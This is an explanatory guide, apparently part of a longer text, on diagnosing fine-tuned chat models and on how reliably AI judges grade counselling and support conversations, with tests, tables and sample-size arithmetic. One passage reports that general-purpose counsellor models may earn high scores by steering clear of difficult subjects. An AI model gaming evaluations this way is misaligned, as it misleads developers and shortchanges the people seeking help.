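If a model asks for missing details only when the system prompt tells it to, training may have been too weak to establish the habit. Or the model may have learned to ask only in response to that instruction, because every training example contained it. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, a guide to a service the company is winding down, recommends putting the best available instructions in every training example. It warns that if they are left out, the model may need more examples, because it has to learn entirely from demonstration. A developer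 who follows this advice and later drops the instructions to save money is using the model under conditions it wasn't trained on.

Scoring the fine-tuned and untuned models, each with and without the instruction, separates these cases. If both models succeed with the instruction and fail without it, their success comes from the instruction. If only the fine-tuned model succeeds, and only with the instruction, training has taught the skill but the model uses it only when instructed.

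Models can also follow an instruction less closely as a conversation gets longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds, possibly because they paid less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grew. *Drift No More?* (2025) describes Llama 3.1 8B exceeding a word limit in the second and third turns, as conflicting requests about style accumulated. A reminder in the fourth turn immediately brought it back within the limit. If a reminder is enough to restore a behaviour, the model is already capable of it, so the earlier failure is poor evidence of underfitting.

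### Five tests in order

Before testing the model, the developer should score the training replies with the same judge and criteria that will be used on the model. If only 65% of the training replies make the right choice, a model that scores 63% has learned to reply about as well as they do. Inconsistency between the people who wrote the replies limits the model in a similar way. In OpenAI's example, people agree on only 70% of the snippets to extract from a text, so the model probably can't do better than 70%.

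1. The developer scores the skill on training conversations and on new ones. The model gets the true history up to a decision and writes the next reply. Low scores on both sets suggest underfitting, while a high score on the training set alone suggests overfitting or too few situations.
2. The developer trains on 20 conversations alone, for perhaps 100 epochs, and tries to fit them perfectly. The loss on them should fall almost to zero, and the model should reproduce nearly every reply. If it can't, the likely causes are a wrong template, wrong token weights, a badly placed adapter or an unsuitable learning rate.
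3. The developer raises the learning rate or the number of updates on the full dataset. If scores rise on both training and new conversations, the first run was underfitted. If only the training score rises, the model is memorising.
4. The developer trains on half the data and compares, as OpenAI recommends. A clear gap suggests that more data would help, since OpenAI expects each doubling to bring a similar improvement. If there is no gap, more conversations of the same kind probably won't help.
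5. The developer prompts the untuned model to show the skill, with careful instructions and a few examples. If it does as well as the fine-tuned model, training has added little.

The second test can fail even when the software works correctly, if two of the 20 conversations have identical histories but different next replies. The best any model can do then is give each reply a probability of one half. As with the choice between asking and advising, this barely affects the average loss, so the developer should also look at which replies the model fails to reproduce. Passing the test shows only that the set-up can learn, and the full run may still have been too short.

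The fourth test is fair only if both runs take the same number of updates, which means doubling the epochs on the smaller dataset. If the two runs perform differently with equal epochs but similarly with equal updates, the developer needs a longer run more than new conversations.

### A worked case with invented numbers

A company trains a chat model on 2,700 of its 3,000 support conversations and keeps the other 300 for testing. It wants the model to ask a question when information is missing and to answer otherwise. The choice is right in 96% of the training replies and in 44% of the replies from the untuned model with its ordinary prompt. The table shows four results the company might get, as percentages of right choices. All the numbers in this example are invented.

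| Pattern | Training conversations | New conversations | Live use | Untuned model with a good prompt, new conversations | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low on both sets | 52 | 50 | 49 | 61 | Underfitting |
| High on training only | 97 | 58 | 56 | 61 | Overfitting or too few situations |
| High on both, poor in live use | 95 | 92 | 60 | 61 | Insufficient coverage |
| No better than prompting | 90 | 84 | 82 | 85 | The untuned model already had the skill |

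Suppose the company gets the first pattern after 85 updates at a LoRA learning rate of 0.0001. In the 20-conversation test, the model reproduces 79 of 80 replies, so the software works. The company repeats the full run at 0.001, the best rate in the customer tasks described earlier. The score rises to 93% on training conversations and 83% on new ones, which confirms that the first run was underfitted. With half the training conversations and the same number of updates, the score on new conversations is 76%, so collecting more would probably help. Fine-tuning was worthwhile, since the well-prompted untuned model reaches only 61%.

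With the second pattern, the company would try fewer epochs and then add new situations. With the third, it would read the failed live conversations. The training customers may have written complete messages, for example, while live customers send three fragments in a row. The model's earlier mistakes could also be causing later ones. To test this, the company can replace the model's earlier replies in a failed conversation with good ones and ask for the next reply again. If the model now chooses correctly, the problem started earlier in the conversation. With the fourth pattern, the company could keep the prompt, unless a shorter one would save enough money to justify the training.

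### When to trust validation loss

Validation loss takes less effort to obtain than scores for decisions, because every run already produces it. O'Neill and colleagues tested whether it ranks models correctly. They took 220 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which differed in learning rate, batch size, task and tuning method, and had GPT-5.5 grade each on 200 test examples. They compared the rankings by loss and by grade using Spearman's rank correlation. A value of −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a better grade, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated.

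Within one model, dataset and tuning method, the correlations pooled over the four tasks ranged from −0.38 for Qwen3 8B with full fine-tuning to −0.88 for the same model with LoRA. When the researchers looked at each task separately, two of the 16 combinations showed almost no relationship. These exceptions may be noise, because each had only eight runs, with losses close together, and a correlation from eight runs has to be stronger than about 0.74 to be unlikely to arise by chance. It may also be that loss is useful for identifying a badly trained model but not for choosing between two good ones.

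Loss did not reliably rank models from different families. Among the untuned models, Llama had a lower loss than Qwen at a similar size on some tasks but got worse grades. Across all nine untuned models, the correlation between loss and grades was only −0.35. A developer can therefore use validation loss to choose a learning rate for one model, but not to choose between Llama and Qwen. Validation loss is also a poor guide to the number of epochs, since it can rise while quality stays the same. The study graded customer tasks with fairly definite requirements, so it doesn't show that loss can rank models by empathy.

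### What judges reward

When developers can't answer the question from loss, most turn to a judge. Judges may reward style over substance, like the one that preferred the less accurate model on maths. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) compared four recent judges with 15 counselling experts. They all rated complete counselling sessions of ten exchanges in Japanese, in which models played both counsellor and client. In some sessions, GPT-4-turbo had only a minimal instruction to act as a counsellor. In others, a structured prompt required it to give two reflections of the client's statements before asking each question. The table gives average scores from 1 to 5 for six sessions of each kind.

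| Rater | Overall, minimal prompt | Overall, structured prompt | Partnership, minimal prompt | Partnership, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | 2.09 | 3.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 2.61 | 4.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 1.50 | 4.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 2.00 | 3.19 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 1.94 | 3.83 |

The experts clearly preferred the structured sessions. Three of the four judges rated the other sessions higher on overall quality, though Claude Opus 4.8 did so only slightly. But when the judges rated partnership, meaning how far the counsellor worked with the client, all four agreed with the experts. Asking judges to rate a specific criterion is therefore safer than asking for an overall grade.

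Across all 18 sessions in the study, the judges' overall scores were 1.17 to 1.93 points higher than the experts'. The judges' explanations often praised a respectful tone, clear structure and quick planning, while the experts complained of directive counselling and shallow reflection of feelings. Running a judge several times doesn't reveal this disagreement, because its scores can be nearly the same each time and still differ from the experts'.

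Counsellor models can also score well by avoiding difficult subjects, which is how *When Clients Stop Following* explains the high scores of general-purpose models. It tested 19 models with resistant simulated clients, and the general-purpose models mostly scored better than the specialised ones. Clients stayed cooperative in more than 70% of turns with the general-purpose models, but argued and denied more with the specialised ones.

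Ordinary users aren't a reliable safeguard either. Chi and colleagues asked 94 adults to rate replies written in the three roles, and they rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful. By majority vote, they noticed only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both identified. The participants read replies to other people's troubles, so the study doesn't show how the people who wrote the posts would have felt.

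### How well judges agree with people

Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. If most of the replies in a test are harmful, a judge that calls nearly everything harmful will usually agree with an expert. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the judge and the expert each call 85% of replies harmful. They would agree on 74.5% by chance (0.85² + 0.15²). If they actually agree on 84%, κ is only 0.37. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of safety in counselling dialogues, the judge agreed with experts 78% to 87% of the time, but κ was similarly low, at 0.33 to 0.39.

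*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful breakdown by skill. Three experts, a group of crowd workers and three models rated 200 conversations in which one person offered support to another. The table shows results for one of the study's four sets of criteria, applied to conversations with a median of 13 turns, and the model in it is Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agreement is measured with weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

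| What the supporter did | Expert with expert | Experts with model | Experts with crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Gave unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Showed understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Dismissed the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The model recognised visible acts such as asking and advising well, which is encouraging for a developer who wants to measure them. It recognised dismissal poorly, even though the experts agreed moderately well with one another. Its figures are sometimes higher than the experts' own, but this doesn't make it better than an expert, because the researchers compared it with the median of three experts, which is steadier than any one of them.

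*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) also found that reliability depended on the criterion. The study compared four judges with clinical experts on single replies from nine models and a human. The judges scored replies too generously but were fairly reliable on guidance and informativeness. They were less precise on empathy and partly unreliable on safety and relevance. These results come from each model's average over 1,000 conversations, so they indicate whether a judge can rank models, not whether it can grade one reply. A judge that adds a point to every score can still rank two versions correctly, but its scores will mislead a developer who plans to release any model that scores above 4.

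Agreement on longer conversations also varies by criterion. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), a model agreed well with trained psychology students on rapport over a stretch of therapy (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less well on emotional reactions (0.60). In *Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of conversations about health misinformation, agreement was weakest on whether a reply took account of the particular person.

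Simple questions make a judge easier to check. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn. Where three or four of the five agreed, the judge's agreement score was 0.80 for a choice between two labels but 0.38 on a rating scale. Some of that difference arises because agreement by chance is more likely with only two options. Asking about one skill at a time is also safer. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 grade four dialogue skills in the same answer and found that the grades were almost interchangeable.

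### Skills that span several turns

Many judges score each reply separately and average the results, which can hide where the mistakes occur. Suppose one model makes the right choice at five turns out of six, with its mistakes scattered at random, and another is right for the first five turns and always wrong at the sixth. Both average 83%, but the first gets through about a third of its six-turn conversations without a mistake ((5/6)⁶), and the second gets through none. A table of scores by turn would show the difference.

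*SKG-Eval* (2026) requires an evaluator to detect replies that look acceptable alone but not as part of the conversation. For example, a model may ask a sensible question that the user answered three turns earlier. A judge that sees only one exchange may also mistake a good reply for a poor one, such as "You haven't opened them", which led the woman with her mother's letters to say what troubled her.

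In an audit of chatbots in mental health conversations, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that average turn scores closely tracked scores for whole conversations. But each turn score reflected only the user's latest message, so it couldn't show how earlier context changed the meaning of a reply. Scoring by turn may therefore be good enough for judging overall safety but still miss a badly timed question.

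Giving a judge the whole conversation helps only if it can find the fault. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of conversations, where one conversation in each pair had a single flaw in one turn. A judge got credit only if it identified the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. Weaker judges tended to label every flaw as evasion. The weakest chose "failed to ask for clarification" about 15 percentage points less often than they should have, so such a judge could easily miss failures in the skill a developer is trying to teach. None of four rewritten prompts brought Claude Opus 4.7 up to the level of the older Opus 4.6, which suggests changing the judge before rewording its instructions.

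The judge should also be a different model from the one that generated the training data. GPT-5.5 ranked second when it wrote the test conversations. When Opus 4.7 wrote them, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third.

### How many test conversations are enough

Suppose one version of a model makes the right choice in 62% of 200 conversations and another in 68% of a different 200. The standard error of the difference is

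SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂] = √[(0.62 × 0.38 + 0.68 × 0.32) / 200] = 0.048

The gap of 0.06 is therefore about 1.3 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about one time in five. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from about 3 points in favour of the first version to 15 in favour of the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real six-point difference, the developer would need about 990 conversations for each version.

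Testing both versions on the same conversations can reduce this number considerably. Suppose only one version succeeds in 30 of the 200 conversations, the second version in 21 and the first in nine. The difference is still six points, but it is now about 2.2 standard errors (12/√30), because the conversations where both succeed or both fail no longer add noise. If they disagree on 90, split 51 to 39, the difference is again 1.3 standard errors and pairing has no advantage.

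As with LIMA's ten test conversations, scoring every turn doesn't multiply the sample by the number of turns. With m turns per conversation and a correlation ρ between turns in the same conversation, the effective sample is

n = (conversations × m) / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For 200 conversations of six turns and a correlation of 0.5, this gives about 343, rather than 1,200.

Errors by the judge also make real differences look smaller. If the judge recognises a behaviour that is present with probability s (sensitivity) and correctly reports its absence with probability c (specificity), the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by s + c − 1. For the lay raters in the study by Chi and colleagues, s was 0.60 and c was 0.86 for endorsement, so a true difference of 10 points would appear as 4.6. Detecting it would take nearly five times as many conversations. This assumes that the judge's error rates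 are the same for both models. If the judge is more lenient with the warmer model, a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more certain, and the developer needs experts to mark some replies from each model.
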